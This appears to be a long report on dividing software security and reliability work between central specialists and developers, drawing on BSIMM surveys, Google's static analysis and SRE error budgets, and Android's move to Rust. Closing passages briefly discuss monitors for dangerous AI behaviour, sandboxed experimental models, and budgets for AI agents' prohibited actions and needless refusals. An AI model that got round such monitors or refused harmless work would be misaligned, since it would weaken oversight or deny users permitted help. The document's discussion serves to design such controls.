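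Assessors hold about 20 interviews at each company, with the head of the central security group, some of its staff, and developers. They then decide which of 128 activities the company does well enough to get credit for. The first edition of the model covered nine companies known for effective security. Today's participants are companies that choose to use the model to manage their own programs, and each must have a central security group to take part.

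This selection limits what the survey can show. InformIT reports that all thirty companies in the second edition agreed that their success depended on a central group, but any company that had managed without one was ineligible. The assessors count activities rather than break-ins and give each activity either full credit or none, so a company that barely qualifies counts the same as one that excels. In 2023, Black Duck added 23 companies and dropped 23 whose data had become too old, so some differences between editions come from comparing different companies.

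Black Duck's *BSIMM14* (2023) counted about 3,600 central security staff for 270,000 developers at 130 companies, or one for every 75 developers. At that ratio, the hypothetical payment company with sixty developers would have less than one specialist instead of four. In *Exploring the Shift in Security Responsibility*, Weir, Migues and Williams analyzed the survey's data on 211 companies up to April 2020 and found a median of six specialists and 800 developers.

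### Six functions that stay in the center

Weir and colleagues, one of whom had helped create the survey, also sorted its activities, which then numbered 121, by who carries them out. They assigned 73 to the central group, including 89% of the activities in governance, which covers policy and training, but only 37% of those in architecture analysis, code review and security testing. The table matches each retained function with one of the 73 activities and gives the share of companies that did it between 2015 and 2020. The reasons in the last column are inferences, since the survey doesn't record why companies organize the work this way.

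| Retained function | Matching activity in the survey | Companies | Main reason it stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Create security standards | 67% | Economies of scale |
| Maintaining shared tools | Build and publish security features | 80% | Economies of scale, rare expertise |
| Attacking the company's own products | Periodically test the whole range of products by attacking them | 22% | Rare expertise, independence |
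| Investigating incidents | Create an incident response team or work with one | 83% | Attackers move between products |
| Granting exceptions | Enforce security checkpoints and track exceptions | 43% | Independence |
| Training others | Provide security awareness training | 61% | Economies of scale |

**Setting standards.** A law on reporting vulnerabilities applies to all of a company's products. If thirty teams interpret it separately, they repeat the same work and may reach different answers. The share of companies with a board to review standards rose from 27% in 2015–16 to 52% in 2019–20. A product team may still know better what its product needs, so it makes sense for the central group to set a common minimum and let teams add to it.

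**Maintaining shared tools.** Suppose a scanner takes 12 weeks to build and one week to adapt to each team's product. A central group can serve 30 teams with 12 + 30 = 42 weeks of work, whereas the teams would need 360 weeks to build their own. But if the products differ so much that each adaptation takes 11 weeks, the central group needs 342 weeks and saves almost nothing. The savings therefore depend on how much the products have in common. This may be one reason the number of companies setting standard technology stacks (approved combinations of languages and components) rose by more than 40% in the 2026 edition. Shared tools also need upkeep. In the same edition, 10% more companies were writing custom rules for their code review tools to catch flaws peculiar to AI-generated code.

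Microsoft found that most developers were not good at attacking the company's own products. Developers also share the assumptions behind their own code, so one who never imagined a customer entering a negative payment probably won't test for it. But the work doesn't have to be done inside the company. In 2023, 88% of the surveyed companies hired outside penetration testers, and Weir and colleagues assigned only two of the seven penetration testing activities to the central group. Central groups are more likely to keep research into new kinds of attack. The number of companies with a team for this research rose by 30% in the 2025 edition, according to IT Security Guru (2025).

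**Investigating incidents.** Incident investigation was the most common activity in the 2025 edition of Black Duck's *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)*, at 111 of 121 companies. Defining security checkpoints came second, with 109. Suppose an attacker steals a password from a help-desk program, uses it to read a store of source code, and uses a key found there to enter a payment database. Three product teams each see one valid login. Only someone who can read all three logs will recognize the logins as a single attack. Product teams still have to repair their own code, but better training would not let any of them see the other two logs.

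**Granting exceptions.** A team that cannot encrypt an old product's data before a contract deadline might ask for six more months. The team is badly placed to judge its own request, because it gains by shipping on time while other products on the same network bear part of the risk. Between 2015 and 2020, 88% of surveyed companies had defined security checkpoints, but only 43% received credit for enforcing them and tracking exceptions. Without a record of the exception, nobody will notice when the six months are over. Enforcement seems to improve with time. Of 18 companies that the survey assessed three times, five enforced their checkpoints at the first assessment and ten at the third.

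**Training others.** Training is the work a central group has the least reason to keep, because a company can buy general courses from outside, though it cannot easily buy advice about its own systems. DEVOPSdigest's *Real-World AppSec Priorities Observed in BSIMM15* notes that all the companies in the first edition of BSIMM gave at least basic security training. By the 2025 edition, only 51% did. Part of the decline comes from a change in format. Black Duck reports that short lessons given when a developer needs them are replacing multi-day courses, and that 29% more companies now offer expert advice through open collaboration channels. The older kind of training has also begun to recover.

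### Security champions

Six specialists cannot sit in on the decisions of 800 developers, so many central groups recruit security champions inside the production teams. A champion is a developer, tester or other team member who takes an active interest in security and helps colleagues with it. The UK Health Security Agency's standard for software teams, *Security champions*, requires every delivery team to nominate at least one. The champion passes questions and advice between the team and the security staff, and should take part in threat modeling, architecture reviews and incident response. Champions need not be experts, but their teams must give them time and training.

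How much time champions get depends on the program. A guide from Black Duck distinguishes programs that focus on training from those that focus on activities. In the first kind, developers take advanced courses and then return to their normal work, with other champions to turn to for support. In the second, they carry out a wider set of security tasks, which takes more time. As a rule of thumb, Passwork's *Building an information security team*, a software vendor's guide, puts security at 10% to 30% of a champion's time. The survey counted 7,500 champions and 3,600 central staff in 2023. At 10% to 30% of their time, the champions would do the work of 750 to 2,250 full-time people, well below the number of central staff.

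In 2023, 80 of the 130 companies had champions. Information Security Buzz reports that in the next edition, 92% of the top-scoring fifth had them. This is weak evidence that champions make software safer, because a company's score is the number of activities it does, and creating a champions program is one of them. Older security programs also tend to have both higher scores and more champions, and Black Duck concedes that it cannot tell cause from effect.

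Weir and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between the share of central activities a company did and the logarithm of its total number of specialists and champions. This explains about 48% of the variation (the square of the correlation), not the 69% they reported. The correlation is also unsurprising, since companies with more security people are likely to do more security activities.

Every participant in the survey has a central group, so the survey cannot show how champions fare without one. Among 70 companies assessed more than once by 2020, many had created or abandoned champions groups between assessments. None had abandoned its central group without starting another, but a company without one could not have been reassessed. Practitioners quoted in *DASP* (2022), a study of how developers adopt security practices, agreed that a dedicated security role helps promote, maintain and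 enforce those practices. Passwork advises companies to appoint central leadership once they have several champions but no coordination.

Suppose the payment company dissolves its security team and names a champion in each development team. Two champions write different rules for storing passwords. One of them changes jobs, and her manager, who is short of developers, leaves the role empty. Another champion thinks a release is unsafe but can complain only to the manager who set the release date. Even if every team started with a capable champion, nobody maintains the common rules or has the independence to delay a release.

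### How Visma added a center

Visma, a Norwegian business software company, started from the opposite direction to Microsoft, wanting its product teams to manage their own security. But some teams might have nobody with security expertise, which could leave their products poorly protected (Agile Alliance, 2020). So Visma created a central Product Security Team to run the core of a security program for all its products. Each product team also chose at least one security engineer to help the others make security decisions (Agile Alliance, 2020).

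Of the four parts of a duty, Visma's product teams kept the task and many of the decisions, while the center took on upkeep of the common program. The center's stated role was to facilitate, which suggests it had influence over the teams more than authority to stop their releases. Visma created the center to make up for uneven knowledge among its teams, which supports rare expertise as a reason for having one. The case doesn't show whether the products became more secure.

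Specialists and developers see different advantages and costs in sharing security work. For specialists, the main advantage is that they can reach more developers. People interviewed for *Secure Software Engineering in the Financial Services* (2021) valued security champions because they gave the security team a direct contact among the developers. *Collaborative Application Security Testing for DevSecOps* (2022), a review of advice from practitioners, describes security teams moving into governance and doing less operational work, while developers take over running the testing tools.

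That can mean extra work for developers. The financial services study found that a champion lets the other developers concentrate on features, but then has less time for features. *DASP* found that developers are willing to adopt security practices if their company gives them time to learn and apply them. It also found that managers sometimes demand a secure product despite time pressure and obstacles that the company has created. A security team that counts only how many developers use its tools would miss this extra work.

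### What central groups lose

Developers did more security work for themselves in the five years to 2020, and central groups also did more for them, although Weir and colleagues had expected the groups to do less. The groups had therefore not simply handed over their work, but the kind of work they did was changing.

Many central groups probably never had a firm final gate before release to lose. Fewer than half of the companies received credit for enforcing checkpoints between 2015 and 2020. Black Duck attributes the recent growth in enforcement partly to automation. As at the payment company, whether automation strengthens the central group depends on who can override a block.

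The evidence that central groups have lost control of priorities is clearer. One way to exercise that control is to publish a list of the company's most important bugs and use it to drive change. The share of companies doing this fell from 20% in 2015–16 to 9% in 2019–20, the largest fall of any central activity. Security Magazine also reported that software security teams in the 2020 edition increasingly answered to a technology group or chief technology officer instead of the head of information security. This can give specialists earlier influence over design, but it also puts them under someone who may be responsible for delivery dates, which is the risk raised in the argument from independence.

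Specialists also lose direct knowledge of the code when they stop reading it. The share of central groups that reviewed code when the opportunity arose fell from 57% to 53% over the same period, and the share involved in software architecture fell from 59% to 57%. Both declines were small, but most other activities were becoming more common. A group that writes standards without seeing how developers work may require something a product cannot do, or miss a change like the payment company's new database library. Champions can report such problems, but this helps only if the central group listens to them.

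Headcount has held up better. In an early edition with 26 companies, the central group averaged 1.13% of the development organization's size, according to InformIT, or about one specialist per 88 developers. Security Boulevard's *BSIMM10 by the numbers* (2019) gives one per 73, close to 2023's one per 75. These averages cover different companies, not always by the same method, but they show no sign of a collapse. Among companies with repeat assessments, central groups grew substantially between 2016 and 2018 and then shrank slightly.

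The specialists who remain may end up with a different career from the one they chose. Weir and colleagues speculate that penetration testing skills and detailed knowledge of vulnerabilities will matter more among champions, while central staff will need to negotiate, teach, design systems and manage by measurement. Someone who joined the security group to find flaws could move to a product team, but security may be only part of that job, and the manager who decides on promotions may care more about features. If she stays in the central group, she may spend her time writing standards and persuading others to look for flaws.

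## Shift-left security and the burden on ordinary developers

Central security groups remain responsible for the standards and shared tools, while developers run more of the checks. Supporters of this "shift left" argue that flaws found later cost more to fix, that developers know the code best, and that one specialist for every 75 or so developers cannot check everything.

Only the second reason, the shortage of specialists, favors having developers do the checking. If early fixes are cheaper, a specialist could also check early. Even with a shortage, a company can save specialists' time by making a mistake impossible instead of asking developers to look for it.

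### Whether late fixes cost more

One widely copied set of figures puts the cost of correcting an error at 1 unit during design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. *Rubric*, an online examination of the claim, traces the figures to the textbook author Roger Pressman, who cited 1981 course notes from the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". According to Hillel Wayne's newsletter Computer Things, Laurent Bossavit searched exhaustively for the institute's study, and it does not exist. Synopsys, which sells security tools, was among the companies that cited the institute when advising customers to fix flaws early.

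Another chart's meaning changed as people copied it. The original claim was that errors made early cost more the later people detect them. *Diseased disciplines* found a misquoted version in which errors detected after release cost more the earlier they were made. The chart's author had not recorded repair times accurately and used averages from other studies instead.

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) found nine sources with data from actual projects. Four covered large systems of the 1970s, and Barry Boehm combined these in a 1981 book that showed costs rising as much as a hundredfold. Nobody can recheck the original data. Menzies and colleagues also looked up nine supposed studies listed in a report on NASA projects. Only Boehm's book used real project data, and four of the others were fictitious examples.

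They then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had logged their work by the minute. The table gives the median time in minutes to find and fix an error, by where it arose and when it was caught.

| Origin of the error | First review | Unit test | Integration test | System test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
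| Code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

Some late fixes took longer, but the times varied so much that nearly all the differences could be due to chance. The only clear increase was for errors from project planning, which took 24 minutes to fix in unit testing and 8 in the first review. Difficult errors may also take longer to fix with delay. The slowest tenth of requirements errors took at least 126 minutes in system testing, compared with 42 in the first review. That threefold rise is still far smaller than the rises in the old charts.

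Most of these projects were small, and all used a disciplined method in which developers review their own work against checklists. Two of the researchers worked for the institute that developed the method. The study also stopped at delivery. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older papers reported steep rises well before delivery. This is a fair answer to those papers, but it leaves open what a released vulnerability costs.

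When a flaw is found after release, the company has to get the fix to every customer before attackers exploit the flaw. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now turn public clues about a vulnerability into a working attack, which leaves less time for patching. In Deming's inspection rule, the cost of an escaped defect includes more than the repair, and the damage from a security flaw may far exceed the cost of an engineer's time. The case for finding flaws before release is strong, but there is only weak evidence that finding them during coding instead of testing saves much repair time.

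### What developers take on

A developer who takes over a scanner has to triage its alarms, which means deciding which are real and which matter. At Tencent, a Chinese technology company, a developer examines every alarm. If she thinks one is false, she writes down why, and a dedicated reviewer checks her decision. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied 433 of these alarms from Tencent's advertising software and found that 328 were false. At 10 to 20 minutes each, the false alarms alone would take 55 to 109 hours to examine.

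Developers also have to learn the rules for writing secure code, which can be correct and still hard to follow. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*, an account of Google's methods, cites a standard that tells programmers not to access memory already released. A developer notices that a program is wasting memory and adds a line to release some of it. Another part of the program, which she has never seen, still uses that memory, so her fix creates a vulnerability. She knew the rule and her own code, but to follow the rule she would have had to know the whole program. This weakens the argument that developers know the code best, since some flaws depend on code that belongs to several teams.

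Deadlines are another burden. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 308 people who work on security in companies and open-source projects. The most common reasons for postponing a fix were the risk of breaking something (28%) and lack of time (22%). Among teams with a dedicated security group or role for AI threats, 43% fixed most new alerts right away, compared with 23% of other teams. Those with a dedicated group or role may also have more money and staff, which could explain the difference. The article's author runs a company that helped pay for the survey.

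### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose the sixty developers at the hypothetical payment company submit 10,000 changes a year, and 1% of these contain the mistake their scanner looks for. The scanner catches 80% of the flawed changes and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones.

- Real alarms: 100 × 0.80 = 80.
- False alarms: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495.
- Share of alarms that are real: 80/575, or about 14%.

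The scanner judges 95% of clean changes correctly, yet six of its seven alarms are false, because there are 99 clean changes for every flawed one. It also misses 20 flawed changes. The result depends heavily on how common the mistake is:

| Share of changes with the mistake | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
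| 0.1% | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |

As developers get better at avoiding a mistake, they have less reason to believe the scanner's alarms about it, even though the scanner works as well as before.

At 15 minutes each, the 495 false alarms take 124 hours a year, or about two hours per developer. That seems tolerable only because this scanner looks for a single mistake. If it looked for fifty, at the same rates, each developer would spend about 100 hours a year on false alarms. Real tools look for far more than fifty, and Google's tool for Java code had 733 checks by January 2018.

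### Why developers ignore security tools

For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, 16 of them professionals at one large company, about tools that examine code without running it. All 20 thought the tools were beneficial. But 19 complained that the results were hard to understand, 17 that the tools were hard to adapt to their needs, 15 that the tools interrupted their work, and 14 about the output, such as the number of warnings and false alarms. Each figure counts the developers who raised that complaint at least once, so it doesn't show how often the complaint led someone to stop using a tool. All 20 had used such tools, so the study did not cover developers who had never tried one.

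False alarms are only part of the problem. Dark Reading's *What Drives A Developer To Use Security Tools* reports that researchers found nearly 40 predictors of whether a developer uses security tools.

Google learned that developers may not act even on accurate warnings. In 2006 it began running a tool called FindBugs on all its Java code every night and listing the results on a dashboard that few engineers visited. In May 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week on the warnings. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, they reviewed 3,954 of the 9,473 warnings and filed bug reports for 1,746, but fixed only 640. Many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix.

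Google later showed warnings while developers were still working on the code, and allowed fewer false alarms from the more disruptive checks. A check that stops code from compiling into a working program must never stop correct code. A check that comments on a change during code review may be wrong up to 10% of the time. The payment company's scanner far exceeds that limit. To catch 80 flaws while keeping false alarms to 10% of all its warnings, it could raise only about nine false alarms, or one for every 1,100 clean changes.

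Google counts "effective false positives", which are warnings that developers see and do not act on. These include accurate warnings that developers ignore because they don't understand them, but not inaccurate warnings that lead developers to improve the code. Reviewers can press "Please fix" or "Not useful" on each warning. If "Not useful" clicks become too common for an analyzer, the team that runs the platform switches it off until its owners improve it. Each day in early 2018, reviewers pressed "Please fix" more than 5,000 times, and analyzers received about 250 "Not useful" clicks.

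This rule puts the burden of proof on the people who write the tools. About once a week, a developer complained that one check was wrong, although it was right every time. The check's owners rewrote its message, and the complaints stopped. But developers may dismiss warnings about a rare and serious security flaw because they don't understand the attack, and under this rule the company could then lose a check it needs.

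### AI-written code and AI triage

AI coding tools have added to the work. In the Linux Foundation survey, 58% said they were shipping code too fast for security review to keep up. AI tools had increased the number of outside components in the code of 60% of respondents' organizations and projects, and reduced it in 16%. Each component needs updates for years. While 83% of practitioners were concerned about the extra maintenance from frequent updates, only 44% felt prepared for it.

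AI has also made it much easier to report a flaw. The developers of curl, a free data-transfer program with many billions of installations, used to pay outsiders who found vulnerabilities. They stopped in February 2026 after receiving a flood of AI-written reports describing functions and crashes that did not exist. Stenberg (2026), curl's lead developer, recounts in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that the reports then became much better but kept coming in large numbers. Many describe real bugs that are not security flaws. He found that better reports take longer to assess, from hours to days each, while the fix is usually quick, and few reports include one.

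His experience supports the idea that developers have knowledge outsiders lack, since the difficult part is judging what a bug means for curl's users. More accurate tools will therefore not necessarily reduce the work. Elsewhere, useless AI-written contributions are still a problem. A survey reported in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) found that they affect the largest projects most, and that the maintainers of those projects rank burnout as their top concern.

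*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. This spared the maintainers from sorting through the raw findings themselves.

AI can do some of this sorting too. The best method Du and colleagues tested, which combined a language model with conventional program analysis, removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms while keeping most of the real ones. Across all the methods they tested, each alarm took 2 seconds to 2 minutes to process and cost at most 12 cents. Most methods did worst on one type of memory error, which accounted for about half of the scanner's recorded warnings. In a separate experiment, *LLM-Driven SAST-Genius* (2025) cut a scanner's false alarms from 225 to 20 and the average triage time by 91%.

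An AI filter may also dismiss real vulnerabilities, as *Trusting the Tool* (2026) warns in reviewing earlier work on general-purpose coding agents. Suppose the payment company's filter removes 96% of the 495 false alarms but also dismisses 10% of the 80 real ones. Developers would see 92 alarms instead of 575, and 78% of them would be real, but missed flaws would rise from 20 to 28. The eight new ones would be among 483 dismissed alarms, so somebody would have to recheck about 60 dismissals to find one. Tencent's second reviewer checks developers' dismissals, and an AI filter's dismissals need the same check.

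### Taking the decision away from developers

Google's security engineers concluded that training developers and scanning their code would never be enough. Even careful experts will sometimes make a dangerous mistake when a program has thousands of places to make one. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* argues that companies should "shift-left even further", into the design of the languages, libraries and tools that developers use.

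The payment company's scanner looks for customers' text in database commands. The library for one of Google's main databases accepts commands only as a special type rather than ordinary text. Developers can build this type from text already in the program or from another trusted source, and they pass the customer's text separately, as data. Code that mixes the two does not compile, so developers have no alarm to judge.

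*Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) calls a module like this a "safe abstraction" and sets two requirements for it. Developers must be able to use the module without having to meet any safety conditions themselves, and the code inside must guarantee that every risky operation it contains is safe. Experts still have to reason carefully about the code inside, but it is usually a small part of the program and seldom changes.

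About ten years before that account of Google's methods, the company typically found tens of cross-site scripting flaws a year in each large web application, such as Gmail. These flaws let an attacker run code in another user's browser. By the time of the account, Google was finding a number in the low single digits across all the applications built on the new frameworks, though some old components were exempt. A small team maintained the libraries for many thousands of developers. Google was assessing its own work, but tougher competition or more careful programmers could hardly explain so large a fall in one kind of flaw.

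Google has advantages that other companies lack, because it keeps nearly all its code in one place and controls the tools that build it. Before a new check can stop code from compiling, the team responsible finds every existing case of the mistake, prepares the repairs and sends them to the code's owners for approval. In a survey of developers who had received these repairs, 57% were happy to get them, 41% were neutral and 2% responded negatively. A company that buys components from dozens of suppliers cannot repair all of its code this way.

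### Android's memory-safety flaws

The best figures on secure languages come from Android. In C and C++, programmers have to avoid using released memory or writing past the end of reserved memory. Attackers can use these errors to take control of a device. Rust, a newer language, checks for most of them when the code compiles. Google concentrated on writing new Android code in Rust and other memory-safe languages.

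Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 they fell below 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time. Because the count fell too, the lower share does not just reflect an increase in other flaws.

Vander Stoep also compares the languages directly. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. A rate based on one flaw is very uncertain, but even the upper end of a 95% confidence range is only about one per million lines. A more serious problem is that researchers have had many more years to find flaws in the old code, so the true difference may be smaller than a thousandfold, though it would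 have to be vastly smaller to change the conclusion.

Rust did not slow Google's developers down. They rolled back medium and large changes in Rust about a quarter as often as similar changes in C++, and Rust changes spent about 25% less time in code review. Many of the developers worked in both languages, which makes the comparison fairer, but teams may have chosen Rust for components that were easier to get right.

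About 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where developers take back some of the responsibility for memory safety, for example to control hardware. The one potential vulnerability was in such code. Google fixed it before any public release, and Android's memory allocator would have prevented attackers from exploiting it. More than 80% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 were unrelated to memory safety, so a memory-safe language would not have prevented them.

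### Moving a burden and eliminating it

Shifting a scanner from specialists to developers only moves the burden, because somebody else then has to make the same decisions just as often. Hiring a central team to sort the alarms also moves it. A library that blocks dangerous commands eliminates the burden for developers, because nobody has to make the decision each time, although a few specialists still have to maintain the library.

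A type of mistake can be eliminated only if a program can detect it without rejecting correct code and developers have a safe way to do the same job. The table applies these conditions to several security problems.

| Problem | Can a company eliminate the decision? | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Using memory after releasing it | Mostly, with a memory-safe language | Review unsafe blocks and old code |
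| Putting customers' text in database commands | Mostly, with a library that refuses it | Maintain the library and convert old code |
| Leaving a risky feature switched on | Often, with safe default settings | Decide on exceptions |
| Running outdated components | Partly, by using fewer of them | Judge whether an update will break the product |
| Showing one customer another's invoices | Seldom | Decide who may see what in each new feature |
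| Deciding which bug reports matter | No | Judge each report, or check an AI's judgment |

A framework can require developers to write a rule about who may see an invoice, but it cannot check whether the rule is correct. Companies can give problems like this to the people who understand the product, and should then give them time to work on them.

Some AI safety measures can also remove decisions that individual researchers would otherwise have to make. A company can run every experimental model on computers with no internet connection, so that researchers do not have to decide which tests need isolation. It can build its training software to refuse any data that has not passed through a required filter. These measures only enforce a step, and somebody still has to make sure that the isolation works and the filter removes the right things.

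Most alignment work is more like the invoice problem. A database library can separate commands from customers' text because the difference is exact. Nobody has an equally exact definition of a harmless or honest answer, so red-teamers have to judge what a model wrote, and a program that scores answers against written rules will sometimes be wrong. If a training team takes over a monitor for dangerous behavior, it also has to deal with the monitor's false alarms. The rarer the behavior, the larger the share of alarms that will be false, and the team will have to decide which ones to investigate while it is trying to finish a model.

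## Error budgets as a source of leverage for specialists

A specialist team that cannot block a release has to persuade the developers each time. Google's reliability specialists had a similar problem and dealt with it by agreeing with the developers in advance on how much failure was acceptable.

### Launching against stability

In 2003 Google put Ben Treynor Sloss, a software engineer, in charge of seven engineers who kept its services running. His group grew into site reliability engineering (SRE), in which software engineers run services and automate work that system administrators used to do by hand.

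The *Introduction* to Google's book on site reliability engineering describes the usual conflict between developers, who want to launch features, and operations staff, who want nothing to break. These goals conflict because about 70% of outages come from changes to a live system. Operations staff therefore add launch reviews, which may check for every problem that has ever caused an outage. Developers soon learn to describe a launch as a minor change, or to split up a product so that fewer features need a review.

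The specialists are also badly placed to judge any one release. Developers know how thoroughly they tested it, while the specialists mainly know how the service has been running.

### How an error budget works

A service-level objective (SLO) is a target for how reliably a service should work over a period, such as 99.9% of the time over 30 days. The error budget is the remainder, here 0.1%. It is an agreed amount of failure, with agreed consequences when the service uses it up.

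Treynor Sloss considers 100% reliability the wrong target for nearly everything except products like pacemakers and anti-lock brakes, because users' phones and internet connections fail far more often than a good service does. Extra reliability also costs money. In an example from Google's *Embracing Risk*, a service earns $1 million, and raising its availability from 99.9% to 99.99% would bring in another $900. The improvement is worth making only if it costs less than $900.

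Suppose the hypothetical payment company sets a target of 99.9% over any 30 days:

- The budget is 30 × 24 × 60 × 0.001 = 43.2 minutes of failure.
- On day 4, a faulty release stops all payments for 18 minutes, which leaves 25.2 minutes.
- On day 17, a mistaken change of settings stops them for another 31 minutes. The total is now 49 minutes, or 5.8 over budget.

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out rules for an imaginary online game, with a four-week budget period. Under these rules, the payment company would halt all releases from day 17 except security fixes and highest-priority repairs. The freeze would last until day 34, when the first outage is more than 30 days old and drops out of the total, leaving 31 minutes. If the first outage had come on day 16, the freeze would have lasted until day 46. Google's own book instead describes quarterly budgets, so a team that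 exceeds its budget in the last week of a quarter waits only a few days.

Thurgood's policy also requires a written review of any incident that uses more than 20% of the budget, which here means 8.6 minutes. The developers must work on reliability if their own bug caused the service to exceed the budget, but they may keep building features during the freeze if the cause was a failure of the company's network. The chief technology officer settles disputes.

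A complete freeze is rare. Google Cloud (2018) calls it a last resort, and teams can slow their releases while some of the budget is left.

### Readiness reviews and handing a service back

Google's specialists also have a say in which services they run, and they carry out a production readiness review before accepting one. The example checks in Google's *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model* include whether an update reaches too much of the system at once and whether alarms cover every failure users would notice. Developers and specialists then fix the most important problems together. Taking on a service this way occupied two or three specialists for two or three quarters, so Google began building approved practices into shared software that developers could use from the start.

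Developers can run a service themselves, so the review is not a veto. It still matters to them because specialists are scarce. Google generally keeps the number of specialists below 10% of the number of developers, and more teams ask for their help than can get it.

After accepting a service, specialists may spend at most half their time on operations. Google sends any operations work beyond that limit back to the developers, who then handle more of the faults and alarms. Specialists can also transfer to another team if a service is miserable to run. In *In Conversation*, an interview on Google's site, Treynor Sloss told Murphy that he would let them transfer and would return the service to its developers once too few specialists remained, a threat he used "all the time".

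Google's *SRE Engagement Model* describes two cases in which specialists withdrew. In the first, their requests for more analysis had been slowing down new defenses against abuse. Google formed an infrastructure team among the developers, and the specialists taught it how to run large services. The specialists could then stop vetting each new feature, and Google reports faster development with no loss of reliability. In the second, the developers of a data system critical to revenue were busy with its replacement, and their relations with the specialists broke down. Google dissolved two specialist teams and made the developers responsible for operations as well. The developers knew the software better and could find faults faster, but they had to learn operations quickly.

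Both are Google's accounts of its own decisions. The first is a good example of absorption, because the developers learned what the specialists knew before the specialists left. In the second, the departing team transferred its knowledge as its last task.

### Why a budget gives specialists power

A specialist with a standing veto has to defend each refusal, usually to people who know the release better than she does. An error budget spares her that argument. As Treynor Sloss told Murphy, "SRE measures and enforces, but we do not assess or judge." Product managers choose the reliability target before any particular launch is at stake, and monitoring software counts the failures.

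The agreement also restrains the specialists, who cannot stop a launch they dislike while some of the budget remains. Google has even applied the agreement in reverse. *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering* (McCoy and Forsgren, 2020) reports that other teams came to rely too heavily on an internal service called Chubby, so the specialists now shut it down briefly on purpose if it has not failed enough in a quarter.

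Error budgets lead developers to police one another, which Treynor Sloss had not expected. Several teams usually share a service, so one team's badly tested feature can use up the budget and delay another team's launch. The second team then has a reason to ask their shared manager for more testing, and can judge the first team's work better than the specialists can.

Error budgets work only if executives support them. Google concedes that developers might not accept a launch freeze without an order from their own managers, and that developers police themselves only if the specialists can actually stop launches. The specialists therefore have authority over releases, but only under a condition that everyone has accepted.

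With an error budget, the company decides in advance how much failure is too much, so people responsible for the schedule have fewer doubts to resolve in favor of release. Developers can therefore take over most judgments about risk. But a separate team must still enforce the limit, which supports the argument for keeping some release authority independent of the production team.

### Loosened targets and unenforced budgets

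Treynor Sloss insists that developers cannot change their minds about the target once a service has fallen below it, but Google's *Embracing Risk* allows a team that has trouble launching features to loosen the target. Revising a target at a scheduled review is reasonable, but a manager who can revise it during a freeze can end the freeze without making the service any more reliable.

GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, publishes its error budget rules in *Engineering Error Budgets*. Each group of developers has a reliability target of 99.95%, which allows about 20 minutes of failure in 28 days. A group that exceeds its budget is supposed to put reliability ahead of new features, but this doesn't automatically trigger a feature freeze. After three months over budget, the matter goes on a meeting's agenda, and the group may face further restrictions.

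Groups can also get an exception, for example to pursue "a significant business goal". The handbook lists one group with a temporary target of 99.79%, which gives it a budget of about 85 minutes, roughly four times the normal one. GitLab also raised the default limit for a slow response to five seconds, so some slow responses stopped counting against the budgets. The change was reasonable because the old limit did not suit every part of the product. Exceptions need approval from senior product and infrastructure managers and come with a review date, which is better than letting groups quietly ignore the target. But managers can still put a business goal ahead of the budget, which an automatic freeze would prevent.

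Measurement was another problem. In GitLab's *Internal Feedback*, the team that had produced the error budget reports since 2021 asked whether colleagues had managed to use the reports in planning. The team also warned that faults in the monitoring system could distort every group's budget.

Google's *Implementing SLOs* calls a target that nobody uses to make decisions "an SLO without teeth". Surveys suggest that such targets are common, but they do not measure enforcement well. McCoy and Forsgren surveyed 572 professionals and found that 46% used SLOs. Among those users, more than half did not review their targets regularly, and 12% had set their strictest target at 100%, which leaves no error budget. Only 12% said that overspending prompted a review of the target. However, a company can enforce a freeze without reviewing its target, and 90% took some action after missing one. Most of these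 actions were internal, a category that could include anything from a conversation to a freeze.

Newer surveys report very different rates of SLO use. In Catchpoint's *The SRE Report 2026* (2026), which Business Wire says had 418 responses, 24% of respondents used SLOs or error budgets to detect or mitigate slow performance, while 67% used dashboards or alerts. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, reports that 89% of respondents use SLOs. The questions and respondents differed, so the figures do not establish a trend. They also do not measure whether error budgets made services more reliable.

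### Budgets for an AI model's minor failures

An error budget may suit AI failures that are frequent, mild and easy to reverse, such as refusing a harmless request. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes limits on how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) take prohibited actions and how often they needlessly decline to act. A company would hold back releases as an agent used up its budget. Counting both kinds of error makes sense because an agent could otherwise avoid prohibited actions by refusing nearly everything. For known security threats, the proposal allows no budget and requires the agent to pass every repetition of every test.

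*The CASE Framework* (2026) instead proposes tying an agent's freedom to the error budget. The company would let agents do more on their own while plenty of budget remained, and send more of their decisions to people as it ran down.

Counting a model's failures is harder than counting a server's error messages because the person or program grading the answers will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a company allows its model to refuse 0.1% of harmless requests, but its grading program mistakes 0.2% of good answers for refusals. The program will report about twice the allowed number of refusals even if the model refuses none. Developers would then have good reason to dispute the count, and the specialists would again have to argue over each release.

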